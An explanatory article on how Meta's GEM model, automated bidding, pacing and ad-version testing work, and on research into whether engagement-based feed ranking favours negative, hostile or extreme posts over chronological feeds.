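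The estimates increasingly come from GEM (Generative Ads Recommendation Model). Meta says it trains the model on how people respond to both ads and ordinary posts. The input includes a history of up to thousands of the user's clicks, views and other actions, along with details such as the user's age and location and the ad's format. The estimated action rate for the lamp could therefore be higher for someone who has watched a dozen videos about reading in bed, even if they have never clicked on a lamp ad.

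Data on ordinary behaviour helps the ad system because, as the same engineers point out, clicks and conversions are "very sparse" among the billions of daily encounters between people and ads. GEM can also use what it learns from video ads on Instagram to improve its predictions for the Facebook feed. Because Meta uses the same data for posts and ads, whatever keeps people reacting to posts also gives the ad system more to learn from.

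GEM is too large to run for every ad in every auction, so Meta uses it to train hundreds of smaller models that run in the auctions. A small model learns partly from what people did and partly from GEM's predictions, which carry more information than a record of who clicked. GEM's predictions can be out of date by the time a small model learns from them, so another component corrects them using recent results.

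### What Meta reports about GEM

Meta credited its GEM model with raising ad conversions by 5 per cent on Instagram and 3 per cent on the Facebook feed in the second quarter of 2025. By August 2026 GEM had trillions of parameters, nearly all of them in tables that represent individual users and items, and Meta was training it on several thousand of the newest chips. Total training computation had grown fourfold in twelve months.

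The 2026 version also replaced separate prediction systems for each app and objective with one central model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)*, explain that it predicts clicks and conversions together across Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other ad spaces. In principle, plentiful click data can then improve predictions of rarer purchases. They report that GEM has raised conversions by 18.9 per cent and click-through rates by 12 per cent.

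Those two figures are hard to interpret because Meta gave no baseline or period for them and didn't say whether they came from live experiments (Rijo, 2026, *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*). In the same announcement, Meta also reported gains of 5.8, 4.1 and 1.6 per cent for "targeted users", a group it did not define.

The figures from the July call at least cover a single quarter and a single app. Susan Li said that GEM, together with models that analyse what people do with ads and ordinary posts, had produced 8.3 per cent more ad clicks and 15.7 per cent more conversions on Facebook. If both figures cover the same ads, conversions per click rose by about 7 per cent, which would fit a system that was getting better at telling buyers from the merely curious. But a conversion can also be a sign-up or an app installation, and a shift towards advertisers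 who ask for those could produce the same rise.

None of these figures show whether the winning ads became more or less provocative.

### Generating the ad to show

On the same call Meta introduced the Meta Generative Recommender. Susan Li said that "rather than scoring every possible ad individually", Meta now uses large language models to consider ads and a person's preferences together and predict the best ad for that person. Meta had put the first such model into retrieval, the stage that Andromeda handles, so the ads it picks presumably still have to win the auction.

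Meta has published little about the results. Susan Li mentioned "notable improvements" from the new retrieval model but gave no figure. Early trials that used language models to understand people's preferences raised in-app conversions by 1 per cent on Instagram. The much larger gains of 8.3 and 15.7 per cent came from GEM and the models that work with it.

The approach could help most with new ads. A language model can process an ad's words and pictures before anyone has reacted to it, and Hutchinson relays Meta's statement from October that the system now makes better matches "even with brand-new ads with little engagement history". If the model can detect from the wording that an ad will attract curious people who don't buy, it could correct the estimate that favoured the provocative lamp ad. But if it has mostly learned which wording gets clicks, it could give such ads an advantage from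 their first impression. Meta hasn't published results that would show which is happening.

Susan Li also said that Meta is building models to recommend posts and ads at the same time. A single model could then predict reactions to both, although an advertiser's bid would still count only for the ads.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, has published more detail about a similar system. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that represents each ad as a short series of codes. To select a suitable ad, the model generates that ad's codes one at a time. In live tests it raised ad revenue by up to 4.2 per cent compared with the previous system.

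Kuaishou then ran into a version of the problem with the lamp ads. At each step the model kept only the most probable series of codes, so it could drop a valuable ad whose first codes looked unlikely. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Jiang, 2026) reports a successor that takes commercial value into account at every step, both in training and when deciding which series to drop. With this and other changes, revenue rose by a further 3.07 per cent. This figure is for Kuaishou's own revenue, whereas Meta mostly reports clicks and conversions, so the two companies' gains can't be compared directly.

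## How automated bidding spends an advertiser's budget

The lamp shops in the auction examples bid a fixed amount for each click or purchase. Most advertisers instead use *automated bidding*, software that sets the bid for each impression based on the advertiser's goal, budget and cost limit. The platform usually supplies this software. Li and Tang (2022) point out in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* that platforms therefore predict what impressions are worth, bid for them on advertisers' behalf and design the auctions in which those bids compete.

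### One multiplier for every auction

Suppose an advertiser could buy any of a long list of impressions. Let *v*ⱼ be the predicted value of impression *j*, which is the expected number of purchases if the advertiser wants purchases and of clicks if it wants clicks. Let *p*ⱼ be the price, and let *x*ⱼ be 1 if the software buys the impression and 0 if it doesn't. The software has to

maximise Σ *v*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

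subject to Σ *p*ⱼ*x*ⱼ ≤ *B* and Σ *p*ⱼ*x*ⱼ ≤ *T* Σ *v*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

The budget limit keeps total spending to *B*. The cost limit, which is optional, keeps the average cost per action to *T* or less.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to replace each limit with a charge for using it up, called a *shadow price*, which is zero if the limit makes no difference. The shadow price of the budget, λ, is the number of extra purchases that one more dollar of budget would bring. The shadow price of the cost limit, μ, is the number of extra purchases the software could get if it were allowed to exceed that limit by a dollar in total.

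Buying impression *j* adds *v*ⱼ purchases. It uses *p*ⱼ dollars of the budget, and it uses *p*ⱼ − *Tv*ⱼ dollars of the room under the cost limit. After both charges, its net contribution is

*v*ⱼ − λ*p*ⱼ − μ(*p*ⱼ − *Tv*ⱼ) = (1 + μ*T*)*v*ⱼ − (λ + μ)*p*ⱼ

This is positive when *p*ⱼ is below *kv*ⱼ, where

*k* = (1 + μ*T*)/(λ + μ)

So *k* is the most the software should pay per predicted purchase. In a second-price auction, it can bid *kv*ⱼ each time without knowing *p*ⱼ beforehand. It wins the impressions that cost less than its bid and pays *p*ⱼ for each. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, derived a more general version of this rule. They also proved that it is optimal, to within a few borderline impressions, only in *truthful* auctions, such as second-price auctions, where a bidder seeking profit does best by bidding exactly what the impression is worth.

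Here are four impressions for an advertiser with a budget of $0.30 and no cost limit.

| Impression | Predicted purchases | Price | Price per predicted purchase | Bid if *k* = $12 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | $0.20 | $10 | $0.24 | Won |
| 2 | 0.01 | $0.15 | $15 | $0.12 | Lost |
| 3 | 0.01 | $0.08 | $8 | $0.12 | Won |
| 4 | 0.005 | $0.10 | $20 | $0.06 | Lost |

The software buys impressions 1 and 3 for $0.28, which should bring 0.03 purchases on average. Any *k* above $10 and below $15 gives the same result. Spending the whole $0.30 on impressions 1 and 4 would bring only 0.025 purchases. With millions of impressions instead of four, the range of suitable *k* values narrows almost to a single value.

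If the budget is the only limit, the formula reduces to *k* = 1/λ, so a tighter budget means lower bids. If the cost limit is the only one, it becomes *k* = *T* + 1/μ, which is higher than the advertiser's target. Suppose this advertiser drops the budget and sets a target of $11 a purchase. The software can now buy impressions 1, 2 and 3 for $0.43, an average of $10.75 per predicted purchase. Impression 2 costs $15 per predicted purchase, but the other two are cheap enough to keep the average below the target.

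With a target of $12, the software also buys impression 4, at $20 per predicted purchase, because the average is still only $11.78. A shop that makes $12 on each lamp should expect to lose 4 cents on that impression. The software buys it anyway because it is designed to get as many purchases as the limit allows, even if the last ones are unprofitable.

Many auctions no longer use second prices. Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, and *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian, 2026) describes the format as dominant in display ad exchanges. The winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid, so with *k* at $12, impressions 1 and 3 would cost $0.36, which is over budget. The best bid in a first-price auction is also no longer a fixed multiple of the predicted value. Bidders mostly use a single multiplier anyway, because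 an advertiser may enter millions of auctions a day and has milliseconds for each.

### Adjusting the bid as the money goes

Real bidding software doesn't know the day's prices in advance, so it starts with an estimate of *k* and corrects it as it spends. This is called *pacing*. A survey by Google researchers, Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, describes a simple method for a campaign that expects to enter *m* auctions. After each one, the software changes the shadow price of the budget to

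λ + η(*p* − *B*/*m*), or to zero if that is negative

where *p* is what it just paid and η is a small step. Take a shop that has $50 for 20,000 auctions, or a quarter of a cent per auction. Each auction it loses costs nothing, so λ falls slightly and the next bid is a little higher. A run of expensive wins pushes λ up and lowers every later bid by the same proportion. If auctions arrive in a steady random stream, the total shortfall against perfect foresight grows no faster than the square root of *m*, so the shortfall per auction shrinks as the campaign gets longer.

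Meta adjusts bids over the day by default, which it calls pacing, according to its *Pacing and Scheduling* guide. An advertiser can turn pacing off for a flash sale or an election debate, and its ad then enters every eligible auction at the maximum bid until the money runs out. When an advertiser changes its budget, the system has to find the right bid again and bids badly in the meantime. Meta advises advertisers to make at most two or three changes a day, and to make them early.

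More elaborate systems keep the same structure. *PRO-Bid* (2026), which uses a generative model, treats the task as choosing a new multiplier at each step, and each bid is still that multiplier times the predicted value.

### What advertisers can ask for

The main bidding products solve the same problem under different limits. In this table, CPA stands for cost per action and ROAS for return on ad spend. Each formula assumes that the limit named in its row is the only one that matters.

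| The advertiser's request | Google's name | Meta's name | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many clicks or purchases as possible for a budget | Maximise clicks, Maximise conversions | Lowest cost | 1/λ |
| An average cost of at most *T* per purchase | Target CPA | Cost cap | *T* + 1/μ |
| At least *R* dollars of sales per dollar spent | Target ROAS | Minimum ROAS | 1/*R* + 1/μ |

For a return target, *v*ⱼ is the expected sales revenue in dollars. The choice between a return target and a cost-per-action target matters to a shop whose products vary in price. If 1 per cent of viewers would buy a $40 lamp and 0.4 per cent would buy a $200 one, the $40 lamp brings more purchases per impression, but the $200 lamp brings twice the revenue. A cost-per-action target therefore favours the $40 lamp, while a return target favours the $200 one.

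None of these targets is guaranteed. Google's *About automated bidding* warns that some conversions may cost more than the target, as impression 4 did. Meta's *Bid Strategy* guide likewise doesn't promise to keep to a cost cap, and warns that a cap may leave part of the budget unspent. The lowest-cost option gives the advertiser no control over cost, and each purchase tends to become more expensive as the budget grows, because the software buys the cheapest opportunities first. Meta also offers a bid cap, which limits each bid instead of the average cost.

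In Li and Tang's model of second-price auctions, an advertiser can get more value by understating the cost per action it will accept, because its rivals' software adjusts in response. However, Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, study the same auction format and prove that understating the target improves neither the best nor the worst outcome for the advertiser among the several ways the market can settle. When each bidder must use a single multiplier, their proof covers only two advertisers.

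### Moving money to the better version of an ad

The software also divides the budget among different versions of an ad. As data accumulate, Google's search and display systems, like Meta's, shift spending towards the more promising versions. According to Google's *Use ad rotation*, they favour versions likely to get clicks, and also conversions if the advertiser uses bidding aimed at conversions. Advertisers can choose roughly even rotation, but Google advises most of them against it.

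The version that gets most of the money may not have the lowest average cost per sale. Jon Loomer's *Meta's Breakdown Effect* explains why. Suppose a video ad gets 10 sales from its first $100, 8 from its second and 7 from its third, an average of $12 a sale. A photo ad gets 6 sales from its first $50, or about $8 each, but would get only 2 from another $50. Moving $50 from the video to the photo would lose three or four sales and gain two, even though the photo has the lower average cost.

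*PinDCO* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Pinterest chooses which version of an ad to show each user. A model estimates how much each combination of picture, title and layout would raise or lower the user's expected response to the ad. Choosing versions this way raised the click-through rate on Pinterest's ads by 3.09 per cent. Pinterest sometimes shows a version other than the model's choice, to get less biased data about versions the model would not have chosen.

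Without such exploration, early luck can decide which version people see. Suppose one version gets clicks from 1 per cent of viewers and another from 1.5 per cent. After 200 impressions each, the worse version has more clicks about one time in four. Say the worse version has three clicks and the better version has one. Software that always shows the version with the higher recorded click rate will then show only the worse one. Its recorded rate will drift down towards 1 per cent but stay above the 0.5 per cent recorded for the better version, so the software will never show the better version again.

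In simulations for *Sequential Selection of Correlated Ads by POMDPs* (2013), a policy that never explored had the highest total earnings until day 65. It then fell behind because it had settled on inferior ads. The risk is greater with cheap generated ads because, as *Exploratory creative pre-ranking* (2026) notes, each version may get only a handful of impressions from any one group of users.

Thompson sampling is a better way to explore. It shows each version roughly in proportion to the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) tried this in a simulation based on the results of a field test. With 30 AI-refined versions and 10 human-written ones, both Thompson sampling and an even split found a version better than the best human one within about 10,000 impressions. At this scale,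 Thompson sampling mainly reduced the number of impressions given to poor versions. When the slate held only the 10 AI versions that had looked best beforehand, none of them beat the best human version.

### Buying the model's mistakes

A bidder that relies on predictions tends to win where the predictions are too high. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) describes two ads that each have a true click rate of 0.5. A model predicts either 0.4 or 0.6 for each, with equal probability, so on average it is right about both. But the system picks the ad with the higher prediction, and three times out of four that prediction is 0.6. The average prediction for the chosen ad is therefore 0.55, or 10 per cent too high. On a large set of real advertising data, the paper's uncorrected models were consistently off by more than 3 per cent for the ads those models selected.

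If purchase predictions were 10 per cent too high on the impressions an advertiser won, a campaign that seemed to meet a $20 target would actually cost $22 a purchase. The software can detect the shortfall in sales and lower *k*. This corrects the average cost but lowers all bids in proportion, so people whose interest the model overestimates still attract higher bids than they should. Fan and colleagues propose pulling predictions towards the average, and pulling them further when the prediction is less certain. Their correction has the same limitation because it deliberately leaves the ranking of the ads unchanged.

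Accurate predictions can also be predictions of the wrong thing. Platforms usually credit an ad with a purchase if the buyer saw or clicked the ad beforehand, a practice called *attribution*, but some of these people would have bought anyway. Facebook's *Understanding Liquidity* (2019) recommends a different measure:

*cost per incremental outcome* = *spend*/(*reach* × *lift*)

Reach is the number of people who saw the ad, and lift is how much the ad increases the share of them who buy. In the invented figures below, each audience has 10,000 people and costs $1,000 to advertise to.

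| | People already shopping for a lamp | People not yet shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Share who buy after seeing the ad | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Share who would buy without it | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Cost per attributed purchase | **$10** | $20 |
| Cost per purchase the ad caused | $50 | **$25** |

Software with a target cost per action spends more on the people already shopping, because their purchases seem to cost half as much, although the shop would get twice as many extra sales from the other audience. To fix this, *v*ⱼ would have to be the difference between a person's chance of buying with the ad and without it. The platform never observes the same person both with and without the ad. It can withhold the ad from a random group and compare purchase rates, but telling 1.0 per cent from 0.8 per cent takes about 18,000 people in each group, by the same formula as for comparing two ads. This test is feasible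 for a large campaign as a whole but not for each kind of impression it might buy.

An advertiser that bids for clicks or comments can be fairly sure its ad caused them, because nobody can click or comment on an ad that never appeared. It still doesn't know whether they are worth anything.

### When every advertiser bids this way

Each advertiser's software sets prices for the others, so the overall result can be poor even when each one bids well. Suppose a lamp shop and a bookshop will both pay, on average, no more than their impressions are worth to them. Impression A is worth $10 to the lamp shop and nothing to anyone else. Impression B is worth $1 to the lamp shop and $10 to the bookshop. The lamp shop gets A for free, which leaves it room to overpay for B. With a multiplier of 11, it bids $11 for B, beats the bookshop's $10 bid and pays $10. It stays within its limit because it has spent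 $10 on impressions worth $11. The bookshop can't outbid it without paying $11 for an impression worth $10. The two impressions produce $11 of value instead of the possible $20.

Aggarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that once no bidder can improve its own result, the advertisers together get at least half the value that the best central allocation would give them. If budgets also apply, each advertiser's value counts only up to what it could pay.

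*Autobidding Auctions in the Presence of User Costs* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof that, when advertisers have return-on-spend limits, the auctions achieve at least half the best possible total value. An impression's rightful winner is the advertiser who values it most. Every bidder bids at least what an impression is worth to it, so if the rightful winner loses, whoever wins must pay at least the rightful winner's value. The value that rightful winners obtain, plus the payments made by all other winners, is therefore at least the best possible total. Each of these two amounts is at most the actual total value, the payments because no advertiser pays more overall than the value it gets, so the best possible total is at most twice the actual one.

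First-price auctions have the same worst-case factor of 2 under return-on-spend limits. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that if bidders seek profit instead and each uses one multiplier, any stable outcome preserves at least 63 per cent of the possible value, though a stable outcome may not exist. The bids of three bidders in a second-price market can cycle indefinitely, even with simple bidding rules. But *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) proves a similar factor of 2 for bidders that use a particular learning method, even if their bids never settle.

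All these results measure only value to advertisers, and they assume that the predictions of that value are right. They include the full value of a purchase that would have happened anyway and deduct nothing when an ad makes a thousand people angry. When Deng and colleagues subtract the harm an ad does to the people who see it, the guarantee no longer holds, and the market may produce almost none of the possible benefit.

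This can happen even if the platform charges advertisers for the harm. Suppose one impression is worth $11 to an advertiser and does $10 of harm to the viewer, while another is worth 10 cents and does 90 cents of harm. With no rival bidders, the platform charges the advertiser exactly the amount of the harm. Showing only the first ad gives the highest net benefit, $1. But the advertiser can use its $1 gain on the first impression to cover the 80-cent loss on the second, buying both for $10.90 when they are worth $11.10 to it. This reduces the net benefit to 20 cents.

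In this case the platform could fix the problem by charging 1.1 times the viewer's cost. The first impression would cost $11, leaving nothing spare for the second. With many advertisers, no single surcharge works for everyone. Deng and colleagues prove that setting a suitable surcharge for each auction restores the guarantee of one half, while setting one for each advertiser guarantees a quarter.

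Their repairs assume that the platform knows the dollar value of the harm each ad does to each viewer. Pinterest accounts for one such harm, which is that taller ads push other content down the page. Hao and colleagues reduce the scores of tall versions, so a tall version wins only if it attracts enough extra response to offset the reduction. A platform can measure an ad's height exactly, but it would have to infer anger or annoyance from hides, reports and surveys to penalise ads for causing them.

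## Why counting reactions favours provocative posts

In the earlier example, the hostile post outranked the calm one because of its chance of getting a reply, which was a made-up number. Whether real feeds also rank hostile posts above calm ones depends on what people react to, whether they react against their own better judgement, and who does most of the reacting.

### Clicks on negative headlines

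The clearest evidence of what draws a reaction comes from Upworthy, an American news site that pioneered clickbait in the 2010s. The site randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story to see which got the most clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines and 205 million impressions. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 per cent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent.

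These are relative changes, and they are small. The average click-through rate was 1.39 per cent, so one more negative word would add about three clicks per 10,000 impressions. Other features of a headline can matter much more. In one experiment, all four headlines contained a negative word, but their click-through rates ranged from 0.66 to 1.10 per cent.

Visitors saw the headlines at random, so a ranking system can't have caused the difference. But editors chose the words, so headlines with negative words may also have differed in other ways, such as how much of the story they revealed. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and reading difficulty, which account for only some of these differences. Negative headlines also aren't necessarily provocative. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful".

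An ad system that tries out several versions of an ad works much like Upworthy's tests. The experiments covered only news stories, though, so the 2.3 per cent figure may not hold for ads.

### Shares and comments on attacks

Attacks on opponents seem to draw far more reactions than negative wording in general. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. Each word referring to the other political side, such as a politician's name or a label like "left-wing", was associated with about 67 per cent higher odds of a share or repost. The increase was 35 to 57 per cent for news outlets and 65 to 180 per cent for members of Congress. For negative emotion words, the change ranged from a 2 per cent decrease to a 45 per cent increase.

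On posts by left-leaning outlets, each word about the other side was associated with 3.3 times as many angry reactions and 2.9 times as many laughing ones. For right-leaning outlets, the figures were 1.8 and 2.5. Words about an outlet's own side were associated with more "love" reactions instead.

The word count includes any mention of an opponent, hostile or not. One of the most shared posts in the study was a liberal outlet's announcement that Donald Trump had been impeached, which contains no insult. Still, the angry and laughing reactions suggest that many of these posts provoked anger or mockery. A bigger problem is that people can share only what they see. Rathje and colleagues adjusted for each account's number of followers, but follower numbers are a poor guide to how many people saw a particular post. If Facebook's ranking was already showing attacks to more people, some of the 67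 per cent is due to the ranking.

YouTube publishes view counts, which helps with this problem. Park, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, studied 397,897 videos that 7 Korean and 16 US news channels uploaded in 2024. They trained a model to estimate, from each video's title and thumbnail, the probability that it condemned someone's morals, praised someone or showed suffering. The table gives the estimated number of views, likes and comments for a video with a 100% probability of expressing an emotion, relative to one with a 0% probability. Most videos fall in between, so real differences are usually smaller.

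| | Views | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea: condemnation | 1.04 | 1.16 | **1.73** |
| Korea: praise | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Korea: suffering | 1.15 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| US: condemnation | 1.94 | 2.28 | **3.04** |
| US: praise | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| US: suffering | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

Videos that expressed condemnation had more comments than their extra views can account for. In the United States they had about 1.6 times as many comments per view as videos that didn't, and in Korea about 1.7 times as many. Videos of floods, earthquakes and other suffering had fewer comments, so bad news alone doesn't explain the pattern.

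The subject of the condemning videos might explain why they drew more comments. They were mostly about political scandals and criminal trials, and both countries held national elections that year. Park and colleagues adjusted for the channel, the video's length and the date, but not for the topic, so people may comment more on politics whatever the tone. The model's classifications were also less certain for the US videos, where the human raters who labelled its training examples agreed only moderately.

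### Acting on impulse

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* models the conflict between impulse and reflection in someone scrolling through a feed. A party guest who empties a bowl of crisps can have the same conflict, and may want a refill or may want the host to move the bowl out of reach.

The user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. Each post is worth *v* on average to her reflective side, but reading it takes time she could spend on something else worth *W*. After each post, she stays interested with probability *q*. Once she loses interest, further posts are worth nothing to her. Her impulsive side ignores all of this. With probability *p*, a post triggers it and she automatically goes on to the next. The paper calls *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

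She therefore wants to read 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average, and impulse adds another *p*/(1 − *p*) after she has lost interest:

*average session length* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*average benefit* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all. Suppose *W* is 1 and *v* is 1.5.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Posts per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
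| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |

The first two changes both lengthen her sessions to 14 posts, so a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart, even if it wants to help her. If the platform can change only moreishness, maximising session length leads it to the last row, where she gets nothing from her visits. If it increases moreishness any further, she quits, and the platform gets no warning because her engagement had been rising steadily.

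Moreish posts can also be better. If *v* rises by 0.4 for every unit of *p*, her benefit rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, with sessions of 11 posts. Maximising session length would extend sessions to nearly 19 posts, where her benefit is again zero.

This model describes how long people stay and does not include anger. It applies to provocative posts only if they raise *p* without raising *v* enough to compensate, for example when an argument in the replies keeps someone reading after she would rather have stopped. That is plausible, but the Upworthy, Facebook and YouTube studies recorded what people did, not whether they were glad afterwards.

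### Who does the reacting

A feed can also favour extreme posts even if nobody is angry or impulsive. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) shows how this could happen if people with extreme views like and share posts more often than other people.

Suppose people disagree about how much good a vaccine does. Each person has an estimate, each article supports one, and both sets of estimates follow bell curves centred on the truth. Most people prefer articles from their own side of the debate, and everyone is more likely to click on articles near the top of the list. After reading an article, some people like or share it, but only if it is close to their own view. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that someone is the kind of person who likes and shares at all is

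1 − exp(−*d*²/2)

where *d* is the distance of their view from the centre, in standard deviations. This is zero for someone at the exact centre, 39 per cent at a distance of one and 86 per cent at a distance of two.

The platform ranks articles by popularity. A click adds 1 point, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η. In the long run, the clicks that go to articles at position *y* are roughly proportional to

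(1 + η*h*(*y*)) × *f*(*y*)

where *f*(*y*) is how common such articles are and *h*(*y*) is the number of likes and shares they get per click. If η is zero, clicks follow the supply of articles and cluster around the truth. If η is large, *h* dominates. It is low in the middle, where readers seldom press "like", so clicks split into two humps, one on each side. In a simulation, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6, and the gap between what the two sides read from 1.8 to 2.8. It also increased total engagement, which gives the platform a reason to do it.

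The result depends heavily on who likes and shares. When Germano and colleagues made everyone equally likely to like and share articles, raising η had the opposite effect. Most people are near the centre, so their likes pushed articles near the truth up the list. This case may fit sport and entertainment, since an earlier study of 10 million US Facebook users found that shares cluster at the political extremes for political news but not for softer topics. The model also places the truth near the middle of public opinion, which makes extreme articles inaccurate by definition, so the result may not hold where most people are wrong.

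Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" update of January 2018 provided a rough test, because it gave shares and reactions more weight relative to clicks. Germano and colleagues compared surveys from before and after the change. In Italy, people who used the internet to form political opinions became 4.6 percentage points more likely, relative to those who didn't, to place themselves outside the moderate centre, from a base of 36 per cent. The shift became clear from the third month. In the United States, Facebook users became 7.2 points more likely, relative to users of other social media, to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, from a base of 19 per cent. Hostility between supporters of different parties also rose in Italy. Germano and colleagues report that rise as 0.9 of a standard deviation in their text, but the figures in their table work out at about 0.12.

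This evidence is consistent with the model but doesn't isolate its mechanism. The Italian survey had no questions about Facebook. Italy also held a general election in the same months, although the estimates were, if anything, larger when the pre-election period was excluded. The American figures come from six surveys spread over three and a half years. The update also gave more weight to reactions from friends, which could have caused the shift instead.

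### A ranking that responds to its readers

Two of the model's three authors then tested the idea on people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026). The study gave US participants ranked lists of ten articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions ranging from strongly left to strongly right. The events concerned gender policy, vaccination, immigration or climate change. Participants clicked on one article and then said whether they would like it, share it, do both or do neither.

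In the first round, 432 people saw the articles in random order. Moving an article up one place raised its chance of a click by about 9 per cent. Among participants with strong views, 50 per cent of those on the left and 47 per cent of those on the right said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of the other participants. People with extreme views did react more, as in the model, but the difference was much smaller than in the model's formula.

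The second round had 1,534 participants, and each choice changed the list that later participants saw. One version of the ranking used a single list for everybody and counted only clicks. The other kept separate lists for the left, the centre and the right, and added 100 points for a like or share. In that second version, 100 clicks from strongly left-wing participants, with the likes and shares that came with them, would give an article about 5,100 points, compared with between 3,100 and 4,100 from people with milder views.

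With the second version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20 per cent more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15 to 20 per cent less often on centrist ones. Strongly right-wing articles rose from an average place of 7.7 in the shared list to 3.2 in the list for right-leaning participants. Participants in the centre didn't change their clicking significantly.

The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show how much of this came from rewarding likes and shares. In simulations based on the first round, each change had an effect on its own, but separating the lists had a larger one. The experiment had only three independent lists for each topic and version, too few to establish a difference statistically by comparing whole lists. Each click depends on earlier clicks in the same list, so 250 clicks are weaker evidence than 250 independent ones would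 be. The results did hold up when D'Ignazi and colleagues grouped the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50.

Participants could like or share an article but not reply to it. A reader who hated an article could therefore promote it only by clicking on it, so the shift towards extreme articles came from readers' approval.

### Likes and reposts in place of replies

Li and Gao argue that X's formula helps unreliable news sources because it lets likes and reposts make up for a lack of replies. They treat likes and reposts as instant reactions, and replies and quotes (reposts with a comment) as thoughtful ones. Among posts about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of all replies, reposts and quotes combined on posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46 per cent on posts linking to mainstream outlets. They propose a formula that requires some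 predicted replies before giving a post wide reach, which would hold back more of the posts linking to low-credibility sites.

In their simulation, low-credibility posts spread further under X's formula than they would under such a rule. They don't spread further than posts from mainstream outlets, and on the real platform they received about a third as many impressions on average. The advantage they get from instant reactions looks slight. With the 2023 weights and the average predictions that Li and Gao report, likes and reposts add about 0.57 points to a low-credibility post's score and 0.54 to a mainstream post's. The low-credibility post's total is still lower, at 3.94 against 4.42.

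They also simulated 2,083 other sets of weights, and about three-quarters of them helped the low-credibility posts relative to the mainstream ones. Halving the weight on replies had the same effect. This complicates the argument that reply weights are to blame for outrage, because a lower reply weight pushed the hostile post down in the example of the calm and hostile posts but pushes unreliable sources up here.

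The two results can both be right, because unreliable links and insults may draw different reactions. Li and Gao count every reply as thoughtful, including angry ones. In their data, angry or disgusted language went with only slightly fewer replies relative to reposts, while condemning videos on YouTube gained more comments than likes. If both results are right, a platform that gives replies more weight will hold back some unreliable sources and promote more arguments.

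### From reactions to reach

Which posts a feed favours depends on which reaction the platform counts. In Korea, ranking by views would favour videos of suffering over videos of condemnation, while ranking by comments would do the reverse. On Facebook, counting only "love" reactions would favour posts about the outlet's own side. Dropping only the angry reaction would still favour posts about opponents, because laughing reactions rose almost as much as angry ones when left-leaning outlets mentioned their opponents, and rose more than angry ones when right-leaning outlets did. Older research is also mixed. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* cites findings that positive posts may be more popular on social media while negative ones spread faster.

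Public counts also leave out the negative feedback that lowers a post's score, such as blocks and clicks on "not interested". Posts that attack opponents may well draw more of this feedback than other posts.

Reaction counts are also totals, whereas a feed predicts each person's reactions separately. Suppose a post gets 1,000 furious comments from a small group of people who argue about politics every day. The model may learn to show similar posts to that group and few others. A duller post with 200 comments from a wide range of people could then appear in far more feeds.

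## What ranked feeds show compared with chronological ones

Several research teams have recorded people's feeds, because reaction counts don't show which posts appear in whose feeds. They compare what a ranked feed shows with what the same person, or a similar one, would see in a chronological feed.

### Anger and hostility

Milli and colleagues compared ranked and chronological feeds for 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed, excluding ads. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author was, and said how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was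 expressing *out-group hostility*, which means attacking or disparaging a group the author doesn't belong to, here the opposing political side.

The biggest difference was in expressed anger, which was 0.47 standard deviations higher in the ranked feed (measured against the spread of ratings in the chronological feed). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68 per cent of chronological ones. For political tweets, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations, which would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 77 per cent of chronological ones. Sadness and anxiety rose about half as much as anger. Political tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations.

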